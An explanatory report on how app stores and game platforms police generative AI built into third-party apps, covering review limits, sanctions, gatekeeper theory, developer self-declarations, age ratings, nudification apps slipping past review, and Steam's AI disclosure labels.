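# App stores and game platforms as safety regulators of third-party generative AI

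## How generative AI reaches people through app stores and game platforms

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. The companies that build the models offer it directly, in products such as ChatGPT, but much of it is built into other software, such as photo editors, language tutors and games whose characters make up their replies. A generative model that a developer has built into such an app or game is an *embedded AI system*. To reach users, the developer normally needs a *distribution platform*, an app store or game platform that decides which third-party software users can get. Apple's App Store and Google Play serve phones, Steam (owned by the company Valve) serves PC games, and Roblox and Epic's Fortnite carry games that their own users make.

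The companies that run app stores and game platforms choose which products to admit, so they also end up policing how the AI inside those products behaves. Their ability to do so depends first on how much of an embedded AI system passes through their platforms.

### One request, from the user to the model and back

*LM-Scout* (Ibrahim, Tuncay and colleagues, 2025), a study of language models in Android apps, describes how these apps handle a user's request. Suppose someone asks a travel app for a cheap weekend in Lisbon. The app sends the question to the developer's server, which can add text the user never sees, such as an instruction to answer only questions about travel. It can also block the request, cap its length or demand payment. It then passes everything on to the server that hosts the model, which typically belongs to a different company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The model's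 answer returns through the developer's server, where a filter may check it, and the app displays it. If the answer needs live data, such as hotel prices, another server with the app's databases supplies it.

Some apps send the question to the model company without going through a developer's server, and some developers host a model themselves. Small models can run on the phone, but large ones need too much computing power. An image app can work the same way, sending a photo instead of a question.

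A *safeguard*, meaning a technical measure such as a filter or refusal that stops an AI system from producing prohibited output, can therefore be applied at any point along the chain. Two apps may call the same model and behave quite differently because one developer has instructed it to refuse sexual requests and the other has not, so a model's safety record is weak evidence of how safe the apps built on it are.

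### What the platform can see

| Part of the chain | Who controls it | What a store can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| App on the device | Developer | The submitted package, version by version |
| Store page | Developer, under the store's rules | Title, description, screenshots, age rating |
| Developer's server, with its hidden instructions and filters | Developer | Only the effects that appear while a reviewer uses the app |
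| Model | Usually another company | Whatever the developer discloses about it |
| Conversation | User, developer and model company | Nothing, unless someone reports it |
| Payment inside the app | Often the store | The purchase, but not what the user did with it |

Apple's staff check apps, updates, bundles of apps, in-app purchases and in-app events, according to its *App Review* page. Developers submit all of these to Apple, but they don't submit the server. Apple partly makes up for this in its *App Review Guidelines* by telling developers to keep their servers running during review and to supply a demo account. A reviewer can then type a question and read the reply, but sees only a few replies, from the server as the developer had configured it that day. The developer can later edit the hidden instructions or switch to another model without submitting anything. Apple forbids hidden features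 and bars apps from downloading code that changes what they do, but a server that starts to give different answers sends no new code. Apple classes chatbots inside apps as software "not embedded in the binary" (the compiled program in the package) and holds the developer responsible for them.

Two rejection notices, too few to generalize from, suggest that Apple's reviewers sometimes suspect an app of using an outside AI model but need the developer to settle the matter. In November 2025, 9to5Mac reported, Apple revised its guidelines to spell out that apps must disclose any sharing of personal data with third-party AI and get the user's permission. One developer posted the resulting notice on Apple's forum under the title *My App Review Rejection*. In it, the reviewers wrote that the app "appears to share" data with a third-party AI service. In a notice quoted in another post, *Guidelines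 5.1.1(i) Help Needed*, they told the developer to reply and confirm if the app used no such service. That reply would be a *self-declaration*, a developer's unverified statement to the platform about what its software contains or does.

Valve also cannot review all AI output before a game is released on Steam. It distinguishes *pre-generated content*, AI-made material that ships with the game, from *live-generated content*, which an AI produces while the game is running. Valve's staff can examine pre-generated art like any other art in the game. Live-generated content does not exist yet at review, so they ask the developer what guardrails are in place. In its *Content Survey*, Valve tells developers whose games call an outside AI service to manage players' access to the service and to collect payment through a method that Steam supports, so Valve handles the payments but not the generated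 text.

Public reviews on the store page do little to resolve AI problems after an app is released. *Understanding the Challenges and Opportunities of Generative AI Apps* (2025), which covers user reviews and developers' replies, concludes that many of these problems cannot be resolved there because diagnosing them requires the prompts, outputs or system logs.

Some platforms also run the software they distribute. Roblox runs games on its own servers, so it can record what happens in them and switch a feature off for everyone at once. When a platform also provides the AI, it controls the model, the hidden instructions and the conversation. Such a platform may still depend on an app store, as Roblox does on phones. Apple treats games that users make inside another company's app as user-generated content, which that company must moderate, so Apple's reviewers check the app itself and leave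 most of the content inside it to that company.

### What the platform can do

A platform sets the rules for entry before an app goes on sale and can change them at short notice. *Apple’s new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification* (Mendes, 2026) reports that on 16 October 2026 Apple tightened its guidelines against *nudification apps*, which can turn a photo of a real person into a fake nude or sexual image. Apple also added a rule against *bait-and-switch*, showing reviewers a harmless app and enabling a prohibited feature after approval. *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes* (Rechsteiner, 2026) reports that the penalties include expulsion from Apple's developer programme. The platform also carries out *review before release*, an automated and human check of an app or update before users can get it. It collects the answers that determine an app's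 age rating, which parental controls use. It decides what appears in search and which apps to feature, and it sells advertising. Apple also requires developers, with some exceptions, to sell most digital features through its own payment system, and it takes a commission.

Google's *Enforcement Process* lists in unusual detail the sanctions Google can impose after an app is released. Google can reject an update, which leaves the previous version available. It can hide an app from search and recommendations but keep it accessible by direct link, or withdraw it from particular countries. Removal takes down the app and its store page until the developer submits a compliant version. Suspension permanently bars the package and counts as a strike against the developer. Google can also restrict a developer's account, which takes down all of the developer's apps, or terminate it along with related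 accounts.

None of the actions on Google's list deletes the app from phones that already have it. An installed copy can keep sending requests to the developer's server after the store page is gone. The developer loses new users and, after a removal or suspension, usually the ability to charge existing users through Google. These sanctions hurt a business that depends on subscriptions much more than one that earns its money elsewhere.

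### How far the word "regulator" fits

In a transcript on openparliament.ca, a witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee described dominant firms, such as those running the Apple and Google app stores, as "de facto private regulators". The witness was complaining about commissions and restrictions on repair, but the description also fits safety, because the stores make rules, inspect, punish and hear appeals. In *The New Gatekeepers*, the legal scholar Rory Van Loo describes private firms that do a public agency's work in a similar way because regulators require it. They write contracts that reserve a right to inspect other companies, and they pressure or punish violators. A store can also enforce rules without such a requirement, and it is then unclear who, if anyone, checks that it applies them evenly. Van Loo warns that even arrangements involving regulators can lead to "unaccountable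 authority" if the regulators design them badly.

Comparing app stores to public regulators is misleading in at least three ways. One is that a store's authority comes from a private contract that gives it wide discretion. Apple tells developers that it will reject anything it believes is "over the line", and it defines that line by quoting a Supreme Court justice, "I'll know it when I see it". A public agency could have trouble defending such a vague standard in court.

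App store operators earn commission from the apps they police. Apple cut its rate in Taiwan from 30% to 26% on 31 October 2026 after talks with the competition authority there. Operators may also compete with the developers whose apps they review. Lina Khan argues in *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* that dominant platforms that sell in the marketplaces they run have a conflict of interest that they can exploit. Google, for example, offers its own AI app in the store where its staff review other companies' AI apps.

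Unlike a government's ban, which applies throughout its territory, a store's ban applies only to apps distributed through that store. Apple points developers who dislike its rules to "the open Internet", and in the European Union and Japan they can also use rival app marketplaces. Apple still checks iPhone apps distributed through those marketplaces, but against a shorter list of rules. In the April 2026 version of its guidelines, that list did not include the ban on pornographic material.

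### Kraakman's conditions

*Gatekeeper* is a more exact word than regulator. It means a party that can prevent another's misconduct by withholding a service the other needs. The standard account comes from the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, who asked when the law should penalise people who neither commit a wrong nor chiefly profit from it, but could have stopped it. Accountants and lawyers with fraudulent clients were the typical case. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, applied the account to internet companies and set out its four conditions. In paraphrase:

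1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties do not deter the wrongdoers.
2. The gatekeeper has too little private reason to stop it.
3. The gatekeeper can and will stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and wherever else they might turn.
4. Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

Kraakman's list also includes the costs to innocent third parties. The list is a test for imposing legal liability, so it includes a lack of private motive, because a gatekeeper with enough motive would act without being liable. But most of the list applies equally to voluntary enforcement. A gatekeeper must be able to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost and have a legal or commercial reason to act on it, and wrongdoers must not be able to bypass the gatekeeper easily.

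Detection seems the hardest of these for embedded AI. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026), a paper on laws against non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, considers an app store that wants to keep out nudification apps. The image operations these apps use are individually harmless and common in ordinary editors. The store could screen apps by how developers advertise them, but many tools that people use to make nude images aren't advertised for that purpose. It could also test what each app does. In one study the paper cites, researchers asked 155 face-swap services to put a face into a nude image, and 70% complied while 30% refused because of some guardrail. Direct testing can therefore distinguish between services, but it risks producing illegal images, and the store would have to repeat it because a server can change after approval. Refusing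 every app capable of the underlying operations would avoid the testing but would also exclude ordinary photo editors.

History suggests that gatekeepers may have little incentive to stop misconduct. In *Understanding Enron*, an analysis of the energy company's accounting scandal, John Coffee observes that during the 1990s gatekeepers' expected liability for going along with misbehaving managers fell while the expected benefits rose. He found it unsurprising that misreported earnings became more common. App stores face a similar temptation because they earn a share of a prohibited app's revenue.

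Badly designed liability rules can discourage companies from monitoring for harm. In 1991 a US court found the online service CompuServe not liable for an allegedly defamatory newsletter because the court believed CompuServe could not screen what people uploaded. In 1995 another court held its competitor Prodigy to a stricter standard because Prodigy did screen content. Congress overrode the Prodigy ruling a year later, but the problem is general. *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (Kraakman, 1998) reviews work by Jennifer Arlen showing that firms may monitor their own staff too little if what they find can increase their liability.

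Kraakman argues in the same article that gatekeepers' success against deliberate wrongdoers depends largely on how easily the wrongdoers can "contract around" honest gatekeepers. Makers of nudification tools can do so quite easily by running a website. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind such images, cites an audit in which Google, Yahoo and Bing all led users to these services. A developer excluded from the phone stores still loses a convenient route to a very large public. Exclusion is probably most effective at disciplining developers who have a legitimate business to lose.

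Kraakman also distinguished *bouncers*, who turn people away on simple grounds, from *chaperones*, who watch and influence a client over a long relationship. A store that delivers software packages is mostly a bouncer, while a platform that runs the games can be a chaperone. An embedded AI system does its harm in conversations that happen well after the app or game has been admitted, so preventing that harm is a job for a chaperone.

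### Measuring whether it works

Platforms can count the apps they reject, but that number rises both when reviewers improve and when more bad apps arrive, so platforms can't use it to tell whether enforcement works. Better measures start with what users can still get through the platform.

The simplest measure is the number of prohibited apps available on a given date. In 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 apps in Google Play and 47 in Apple's store that could digitally undress women, wholly or down to minimal clothing, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*. This count is a minimum because it includes only the apps the group found. The group put the apps' combined downloads at more than 705 million and their revenue at $117 million. Those totals cover all uses of the apps, so nobody can tell from them how many fake nudes people made.

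The share of approved apps with working safeguards can be compared between stores and between years because it accounts for how many apps were approved. A safeguard counts as working only if a tester sent prohibited requests and the app refused them; a developer's promise of a filter is not enough. A related measure is the *violation rate*, the share of an AI system's outputs that break the platform's rules under stated conditions. The rate is hard to interpret without those conditions, because an app may refuse a blunt request but comply with a rephrased one.

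Time to removal can be measured from the day an app appears or from the day someone complains about it. A long delay suggests poor detection in the first case and slow complaint handling in the second. Harm accumulates until the app is removed. *Detecting and Characterising Mobile App Metamorphosis in Google Play Store* (2024) describes a counterfeit app, unrelated to AI, that reached about 200,000 downloads before it disappeared from the store.

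Removing an app achieves little if the same software comes back, so returns should be measured separately, though they are hard to measure. The same study found that even top apps could change their appearance, description or developer name, while Google Play showed new users none of that history. Researchers who match apps by name will therefore miss many of the returns.

Outsiders can partly measure minors' exposure by counting the prohibited apps with an age rating low enough for a child's account to install them. Determining how many children used those apps requires the platforms' and developers' own records, as surveys of teenagers give only an approximation.

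## What developers declare: questionnaires, promised safeguards and age ratings

Distribution platforms get most of their information about an embedded AI system from the developer who built it in. Apple's App Store gains an average of 1,863 new apps a day and Google Play 1,617, according to Denipitiyage, Seneviratne and Seneviratne (2026) in *QwenSafe*, a study of app age ratings. At that volume, asking developers what their software does is much less work than checking it independently. The developer fills in a questionnaire, and the store uses the answers to set an age rating, write notices for customers and decide what its reviewers should look at.

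The developers who answer these questionnaires may have the most to lose from answering honestly. This is less of a problem when someone can check the answers against the product, which is easy for some questions and nearly impossible for others.

### Steam's content survey

Steam's questions about AI are unusually explicit. Developers must complete Valve's three-part content survey before submitting a game and its store page for review.

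The first part covers general content and generates ratings for several regional rating boards. The second covers mature content, such as violence and sex. Valve uses the answers to decide how the game appears to customers who have set preferences about such material. Developers must declare all adult content in the files they upload, even if players cannot reach it. This is sensible because a later update could unlock that content.

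Valve rewrote the third part, on generative AI, in January 2026. *Steam Quietly Changes AI Disclosure Rules* (Lynch, 2026) reproduces the new questions. Developers first say whether they used generative AI to make any content for the game, its store page or its marketing. They then say whether they used it for pre-generated content and, separately, whether the game uses AI to generate "content or code during gameplay".

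Valve also narrowed what developers must declare. Its form now states that efficiency gains from AI-powered development tools are "not the focus of this section", as quoted by GosuGamers in *Steam revises AI policy while keeping generative content disclosure intact*. The disclosure covers content that ships with the game and that players consume, so a studio must declare AI-written dialogue but not its programmers' use of a coding assistant. Lynch objects that this hides AI use in concept art, where it may take work from artists. That is a fair complaint about labour, but the change does little to reduce safety, because a sketch can't harm players who never see it.

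For both kinds of AI content, the developer promises under Steam's distribution agreement that the game contains nothing illegal or infringing and matches its marketing. Valve kept an extra question for live-generated content when it rewrote the disclosure form, PC Gamer reports in *Steam updates AI disclosure form*. The developer must say what guardrails will stop the AI from producing illegal content.

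Valve says that its team compares the survey answers with the game and the store page. Once Valve has approved the game, a developer who wants to change an answer has to write to Steam Support, summarise what is new and explain how a tester can reach it. This rule stops developers from quietly rewriting their answers after something goes wrong, but it doesn't stop them from switching to a different model on a remote server without telling Valve.

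Valve bans one category of game whatever safeguards the developer promises: those that generate adult-only sexual content live. It says such games could impair its ability to enforce legal limits and meet customers' expectations. Valve does allow adult-only sexual content that is fixed before release, so it evidently thinks its survey and review can handle this material if it can inspect it beforehand, and that a description of guardrails is not an adequate substitute for that inspection.

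### Safeguards that nobody outside can inspect

For every other kind of live-generated content, Valve relies before release on the developer's description and on what its staff see while they play. In its published instructions, Valve sets no minimum standard for guardrails and does not ask for test results. A developer could answer the question by describing a blocklist of rude words or a second AI model that checks every reply. The question also covers only illegal content. A game character that encourages a player to starve herself could be legal in many places, so a developer could answer truthfully without having considered that possibility.

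Outsiders know even less. A researcher who buys the game can type a prohibited request and see how the character responds. If the character refuses, the refusal may come from the filter the developer described to Valve or from the model company's own safeguards, in which case the developer may have built nothing. If the character complies, the promised filter may be missing, or it may exist and have failed once. With enough requests, the researcher can estimate a violation rate, which is what matters to players, but only someone with access to the developer's server could tell whether the declaration was true.

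Developers' AI disclosures vary in detail, and many are very short. Bazzaz and Cooper (2026), in *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games*, describe an earlier analysis by Yihan Zhang of 584 AI disclosures on games released in 2024, which ranged from a single vague phrase to detailed reflections on method. *Three years of AI on Steam*, by a writer called fragwyz, counted 53,597 games released between July 2023 and July 2026. Among 400 randomly chosen AI games that had sold poorly, the median disclosure was 13 words long, and 35% of disclosures were a single line of ten words or fewer. Among 138 successful games the median was 22 words, which still leaves little room to explain what an AI does and what safeguards it has.

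Some developers also declare late. Using archived copies of store pages, fragwyz found that 22% of AI games with significant revenue had added the disclosure after release, in one case 20 months after. These late additions cluster around the January 2026 rewrite, which fragwyz plausibly interprets as a sign of a compliance sweep. A late disclosure does not prove that a developer lied, because Steam had no such disclosure before January 2024, so games released in 2023 could only add it later, and other developers may have introduced AI in an update. The method also cannot detect developers who used AI and never disclosed it. *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (2026) similarly treats Steam's totals as minimums, because developers report their own AI use and enforcement is loose.

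### What other stores ask about AI

Most other stores have no equivalent. In February 2026 Stuff reported, in *Are video game developers using AI?*, that it found no clear AI disclosure on the mobile app stores, the Nintendo, PlayStation and Xbox console stores, the Epic Games Store, or GOG, a smaller shop for PC games. The report covered only what customers can see, and a store could still question developers privately.

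Apple's November 2025 rule on third-party AI covers the personal data that apps send to a model but not the model's output. A nudification app could therefore comply by telling users that it will send their photo to another company's server.

On phones, the age-rating questionnaire is the developer's main standing declaration of what an app may show its users. These questionnaires derive from rating schemes for films and boxed games, whose contents do not change after they are rated.

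### From questionnaire to age rating

Apple runs its own rating scheme, with regional exceptions. Google Play uses the questionnaire of the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC), a group of rating authorities from different parts of the world. In both stores, the developer answers questions about the app, and a fixed set of rules converts the answers into a rating.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via ChatGPT to Protect Children from Age-Inappropriate Apps*, set out the conversion that Apple used until recently. The developer went through a list of content types and reported for each one whether the app contained it and how much. Each answer corresponded to a minimum age:

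| Content declared | Infrequent or mild | Frequent or intense |
|---|---|---|
| Cartoon or fantasy violence | 9+ | 12+ |
| Profanity or crude humour | 9+ | 12+ |
| Mature or suggestive content | 9+ | 17+ |
| Sexual content or nudity | 12+ | 17+ |
| Realistic violence | 12+ | 17+ |
| Nothing on the list | 4+ | 4+ |

The highest of these ages became the app's rating. A game with mild cartoon violence, frequent crude jokes and occasional nudity scored 9, 12 and 12, and so received 12+. Concealing the nudity would not have changed the rating, because the jokes alone justified 12+. But a developer could lower the rating of an app with suggestive material from 17+ to 9+ by describing that material as infrequent.

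Apple has since replaced its 12+ and 17+ age ratings with 13+, 16+ and 18+, and has added questions to its developer questionnaire on subjects such as medical information and the controls available inside the app. According to Denipitiyage and colleagues, developers still choose whether to classify content as mild or infrequent, or as intense or frequent.

IARC applies each region's standards to a single set of questionnaire answers. A game therefore gets one rating from the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) in the Americas, another from Pan European Game Information (PEGI) in Europe and another under the Australian scheme. This saves developers a great deal of paperwork, but one false answer makes the rating unreliable in every region.

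A difference between two ratings does not prove that anyone lied. Denipitiyage and colleagues cite a well-known life-simulation game that was rated R18+ on Android and 15+ on Apple's store in Australia. The Android rating was based on simulated gambling and in-game purchases, while Apple's listing cited sexual content, alcohol and suggestive themes. The developer had answered two different questionnaires, and both sets of answers may have been honest. The same caution applies to an earlier study they cite, which found inconsistent ratings across agencies for 19.25% of apps.

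Other cases are harder to excuse. Denipitiyage and colleagues also cite a study of British games with loot boxes, which are randomised rewards that players can buy. It found that some apps rated 4+ or 9+ told users inside the app that they had to be 18, so at least one of the developer's two statements was wrong.

Researchers have tried to automate the checking. Denipitiyage and colleagues trained an AI model to read an app's description and screenshots and identify which of 12 Apple content descriptors applied. It found 2.1% more of the descriptors that were present than Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did, and more than twice as many as the same model before training. Such a tool could flag a violent game whose developer calls it peaceful. It is less useful against a developer who intends to deceive, because the developer also writes the description and picks the screenshots. Some older research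 has a similar problem, because it took Apple's ratings as the correct answers although those ratings begin with developers' own responses.

### Rating a conversation

An embedded AI system makes the questionnaire harder to answer, even for an honest developer. Suppose one in a thousand of a chatbot's replies were sexual. A user who receives 50 replies a day would see one about every 20 days, but an app with 100,000 such users would produce 5,000 a day. The questionnaires were written for content with a fixed quantity, and it is not obvious which of these figures the developer should use.

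AI companion apps, in which users hold long conversations with an artificial friend or partner, can vary widely in how much erotic or objectifying content they contain. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the five most-used companion apps on Google Play that met its criteria. The researchers followed a fixed script in each app, before and after paying for a subscription, and recorded 32 instances of such content. One app accounted for 24 of them and another for none. In the app with 24, the researchers received sexually explicit messages and could not always tell whether a person or an AI had written them.

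One rating therefore can't fit all companion apps, so a store needs accurate answers about each app. Rauh and colleagues measured content but did not check the accuracy of ratings, and five short walk-throughs can't establish how often a long-term user would see such material. They also cite a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, in which 72% had used an AI companion at least once and 52% did so regularly.

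A companion's content can also change as a relationship goes on. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that appeared to be by or about teenagers. One recurring complaint was that a companion had drifted into a romantic or sexual role that the user did not want. The posts can't show how common this is, because people post about bad experiences more readily than dull ones and the researchers used an AI classifier to guess which posts were relevant to teenagers. But a questionnaire completed once, before release, is badly suited to catching such changes, since a developer who tried the companion for an afternoon could answer "none" in good faith.

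### The test with a 13-year-old's account

Parental controls depend on what developers declare. When a parent restricts a phone to apps suitable for a 13-year-old, the phone compares each app's rating with that limit but does not examine the app itself, so an app whose developer has understated its content passes. Laws that require stores to verify a user's age do not remove this weakness, because a store that knows a child's exact age can still compare it with a false rating.

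In October 2026 the Tech Transparency Project published a test of how this works for nudification apps, *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify Apps*. Bloomberg, in *Apple, Google Offer 'Nudify' Apps Despite Policies Against Them* (2026), describes the group as a research arm of the nonprofit Campaign for Accountability. The group campaigns against large technology companies, including Apple and Google, so it has an interest in finding many such apps, but its method is clear enough for others to repeat.

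The researchers set up four accounts, two with Apple and two with Google, all for a 13-year-old boy living in the United States. They left the default settings on one account in each pair. On the other, they turned on parental controls, limited the account to apps rated suitable for age 13, and required a parent's approval for every download and purchase. Neither company required or suggested these controls during account setup.

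They then ran the same list of searches on each account. Some terms were explicit, and the stores blocked several of those. Others were ordinary phrases someone might use to find a photo or video editor. For each search that worked, the researchers downloaded the first 15 apps, including any advertised ones, and tested whether each would undress or sexualise a person in a photo. All the photos were AI-generated and showed women who do not exist.

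Across the four accounts they found 135 different apps that did so. EconoTimes, in *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026), gives the numbers for each account:

| Store | Default settings | Parental controls on |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's App Store | 61 | 24 |
| Google Play | 47 | 51 |

The right-hand column is more informative about age ratings, because an app could reach those accounts only if its rating made it available to a 13-year-old. So 24 of Apple's apps and 51 of Google's could produce sexualised images and were rated as suitable for young teenagers. Apple's controls seem to have kept out more than half of the apps that the default account could get, which suggests that many of those had higher ratings. Google's controls made no visible difference, probably because nearly all the apps found there already had low ratings. The small increase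 at Google is not meaningful, because each condition had only one account and search results can change from day to day.

The controls also required a parent to approve each download. The researchers gave that approval themselves, from a linked parent account, whenever the app's rating allowed it. A real parent might have looked at the app and refused. The test therefore shows what happens when parents trust the ratings, as the system encourages them to, not that a child could have installed the apps alone. The approval requirement itself failed when the researchers bought paid features with gift cards and the parent accounts received no alert. Apple told the group that those purchases should have required approval and that it was investigating.

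The total of 135 depends on a broad definition. The group counted apps that could show a person partly naked or put someone in a bikini or lingerie, and it did not say how many could produce full nudity. Apple objected to calling some of the editing apps nudification apps, and the download figures give that objection some support. The group put the apps' combined downloads at 5.5 billion, about 41 million per app, so the list must include some very popular general-purpose editors. But a popular editor that will undress a classmate on request does the same damage as an obscure one, and the fact that most people use it for ordinary photo editing does not make a 9+ rating more accurate.

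Apple replied that it prohibits nudification apps and removes developers who add nudification features after review. Google said that it does not allow apps that let users "nudify images of people", and that it had suspended violating apps and restricted related searches. By 28 September Apple had removed 25 of the apps the group identified and Google had removed six. These removals support part of the group's findings, but they did not include most of the 135 apps. Neither company directly addressed the ratings in its statement. Because the researchers used simulated accounts, they could not measure how many teenagers use these apps or what they make with them.

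The ratings problem had come up twice already that year. In January, *Broken Promises*, a report by the Tech Transparency Project, described an app rated 13+ on Google Play and 9+ in Apple's store. Its terms of service banned sexually explicit content, but when the researchers asked it for a topless video of a woman in a photo, it produced one without resistance. Neither what the developer told the stores nor what it told users matched how the app behaved. In April the group's next report identified 31 apps rated suitable for minors, according to IBTimes UK in *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*. The three investigations used different searches, so their results can't be used to establish a trend.

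These apps also show a problem with age ratings that better questionnaires would not fix. Both stores ban nudification apps for users of every age, so if a developer truthfully declared that an app undresses people in photos, the store would reject it rather than rate it 18+. A developer can get such an app into the store only by not disclosing what it does, and then has no reason to choose a high rating. Ratings are therefore likely to be inaccurate wherever banned apps get past review.

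### Privacy labels as a precedent

Researchers have measured how often developers' declarations about personal data are wrong, but nobody has yet done the same for declarations about AI safeguards. Since December 2020 Apple has required developers to state on the store page what data their apps collect, and Google introduced a similar section in 2022. Developers fill in both forms themselves. These privacy declarations are unusually easy to check, because a researcher can record the data that leaves a phone and compare it with the label.

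In *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest* (2022), Simon Koch and colleagues compared the privacy labels of 1,687 iPhone apps with the data the apps sent. At least 276 of the apps, or 16%, sent data that their labels did not declare. The real share was probably higher, because the researchers opened each app without using it and so missed any data it would have sent later. Mozilla's *See No Evil* (2023) compared Google's labels for 40 popular apps with the apps' privacy policies and found discrepancies in nearly 80%. Because Mozilla compared company statements only with each other, its figure is evidence of carelessness and inconsistency but not of hidden data flows.

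Denipitiyage and colleagues also cite a finding that 81.25% of apps in Google Play's "family-friendly" category contained trackers, which Google prohibits in apps for children. A tracker in an app's code may never send anything, so this too is only indirect evidence of what happens to children's data. Still, it suggests that a store can leave a violation in place even when the rule is clear, the declaration is explicit and software could find the violation.

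These figures are several years old or come from earlier studies, and none concerns generative AI. They are still a useful guide to what self-declaration achieves when stores do little to check it. Many of the errors are probably honest, since developers often build apps from other companies' components and do not know everything those components transmit. The same will be true of developers who rent a model. Outsiders can record an app's data traffic with an ordinary laptop, but they cannot inspect a filter on a remote server, so developers are unlikely to describe the filter more accurately than the traffic.

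### When a false answer pays

Some misstatements are deliberate, and the reasoning behind them is simple. Denipitiyage and colleagues point out that a lower rating lets an app reach a wider audience. Let *G* be what a developer gains from a false declaration compared with a true one, *p* the chance that the store detects it, and *L* what the developer loses if caught. A developer who cares only about money will make the false declaration when

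*G* > *p* × *L*.

In an example with invented numbers, an AI photo app would earn $50,000 a year with an honest rating of 18+ and $90,000 with a false rating of 9+, so *G* is $40,000. The developer expects a 10% chance that the store would detect the lie, and detection would cost $200,000 in lost business. The expected loss is therefore $20,000, and lying would earn the developer $20,000 more on average than honesty. To make honesty the better choice, the store would have to raise the chance of detection above 20% or the loss above $400,000.

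The loss varies between developers. A large studio that would forfeit $5 million if the store closed its account should tell the truth even if the chance of detection is only 1%, because the expected loss of $50,000 exceeds the $40,000 gain. A newcomer with a disposable account might lose only $30,000, so if it keeps the $40,000, lying is profitable even when detection is certain. No amount of checking deters this developer as long as the store acts only at the end of the year.

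If the store finds the false rating sooner, after one month, the newcomer has gained only about $3,300, and a detection chance of just over 11% is enough to make the lie unprofitable. For developers with little to lose, the speed of detection may matter more than the size of the penalty.

The penalty also has to be more than a correction. In its April report, *Dangerous by Design*, the Tech Transparency Project says that after its January findings, Apple and Google each removed more than two dozen apps, while the listed age ratings of other apps rose. If a higher rating was the only consequence for those apps' developers, *L* was close to zero. They had benefited from the lower rating while it lasted, and then received the rating an honest developer would have had from the start.

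The formula leaves out a lot. Many developers would not lie about a children's rating, whatever they stood to gain. Others make false statements because they misread the question or never tested their own chatbot, and a heavier penalty will make them more careful only if they know they might be wrong. Developers may also be tempted to claim a safeguard they don't have, because this saves them the expense of building a filter and running it on every message. Since outsiders can't confirm that the filter exists, *p* may be very small.

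### What declarations are good for

The questionnaires still have some use. Most developers are not trying to deceive the store, and a question can show them what safeguards they need. A small studio that has connected a game character to a language model may not have thought about illegal output until Valve asked what would prevent it. Valve also says the answers help it identify whether a product needs changes. A reviewer with limited time can go straight to live-generated dialogue if a game declares it, and skip searching for it otherwise.

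Honest declarations also allow automatic controls to work on the apps they describe. In the October test, parental controls on the Apple account seem to have filtered out dozens of apps that were rated high enough to be blocked. Bans on whole categories, such as Valve's ban on live-generated adult sexual content, are likewise easy to apply to developers who answer truthfully.

A declaration may be most useful after something has gone wrong. If a store finds sexual content in a chatbot, it can compare the product with the developer's dated statement. If the statement was false, the store can treat that as a breach in itself, without having to prove what the developer intended. Without a declaration, the store would have to decide whether the developer was negligent, unlucky or dishonest, and the developer could say that nobody asked. Valve's rule against editing the survey after approval helps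 preserve this kind of evidence.

A developer's declaration is better evidence when it is specific enough to check. If a developer states that a second model screens every reply and blocks sexual content involving minors, a tester can disprove the claim with a counterexample, and the store can demand the screening records. A statement such as "we use industry-standard filters" is so vague that it would be hard to disprove.

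## AI disclosure labels on store pages

Valve shows customers some of what developers declare about AI through a *disclosure label*, a notice on the store page that says a product uses generative AI, based on the developer's self-declaration. On Steam, the notice is headed "AI Generated Content Disclosure", followed by the developer's description. Few other stores have anything similar, so almost all the evidence on how such labels work comes from Steam.

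### How the label came about

Valve created the label because of doubts about the law. In June 2023 it told developers that it needed time to learn about AI, which it called "legally murky". *Valve welcomes AI games onto Steam* (Kerr, 2024) reports that in January 2024 Valve decided to accept most games with AI content if developers completed a new AI section of its content survey. The store page would show much of what they wrote there, so that customers could understand how the game used AI. To deal with illegal output from live systems, Valve relied instead on developers' guardrails and players' reports.

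The original definition covered any content, including code, that a developer had created with the help of AI tools, so a programmer who accepted one line from a coding assistant arguably had to disclose it. PC Gamer had raised similar borderline cases, such as using an AI fill tool on concept art that the public would never see.

The January 2026 rewrite settled most of these by limiting disclosure to content that players consume. Valve's examples, as quoted by PCGamesN, are "artwork, sound, narrative, localization, etc." AI images on the store page or in advertisements also count, according to VGC's *Valve has ‘significantly’ rewritten Steam’s rules*. But in March, Valve's public instructions still had the 2024 definition, which included code, so a developer who read both texts could reasonably be unsure whether to disclose AI-written code.

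Tom's Hardware reports that *My Summer Car* has an AI disclosure label because of some AI-generated paintings inside the main house. *inZOI* has one for a much larger use of AI, which generates textures and helps run the characters, according to WN Hub's *A study reveals that 7% of the entire game catalog on Steam*. Both games carry the same heading, although the behaviour of *inZOI*'s characters can change, unlike the paintings in *My Summer Car*.

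The third game is the *Tomb Raider* remake. Its developer, Crystal Dynamics, disclosed some use of AI but said the finished game's content would be "human-crafted". *‘Tomb Raider’ Remake Developed Using Some AI, Everyone Freaks, Crystal Dynamics Responds* points out that such a game should not need a label under the 2026 rule. A game can therefore carry the label without containing AI content, and a studio that uses AI coding tools every day can correctly omit it.

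### Counting the labels

The most quoted growth figure is that the share of new Steam games disclosing AI use rose from 1.7% in January 2024 to 49.9% in October 2026. According to the Japanese trade report *Steam新作の生成AI使用、2026年10月は約半数が開示* (松本, 2026), the figure comes from a Reddit user who tallied the AI flags on about 63,600 games released since the start of 2024. Output Lag's *Steam released 5,253 games in November* (2026) puts the next month's share at 53%, or 2,790 games.

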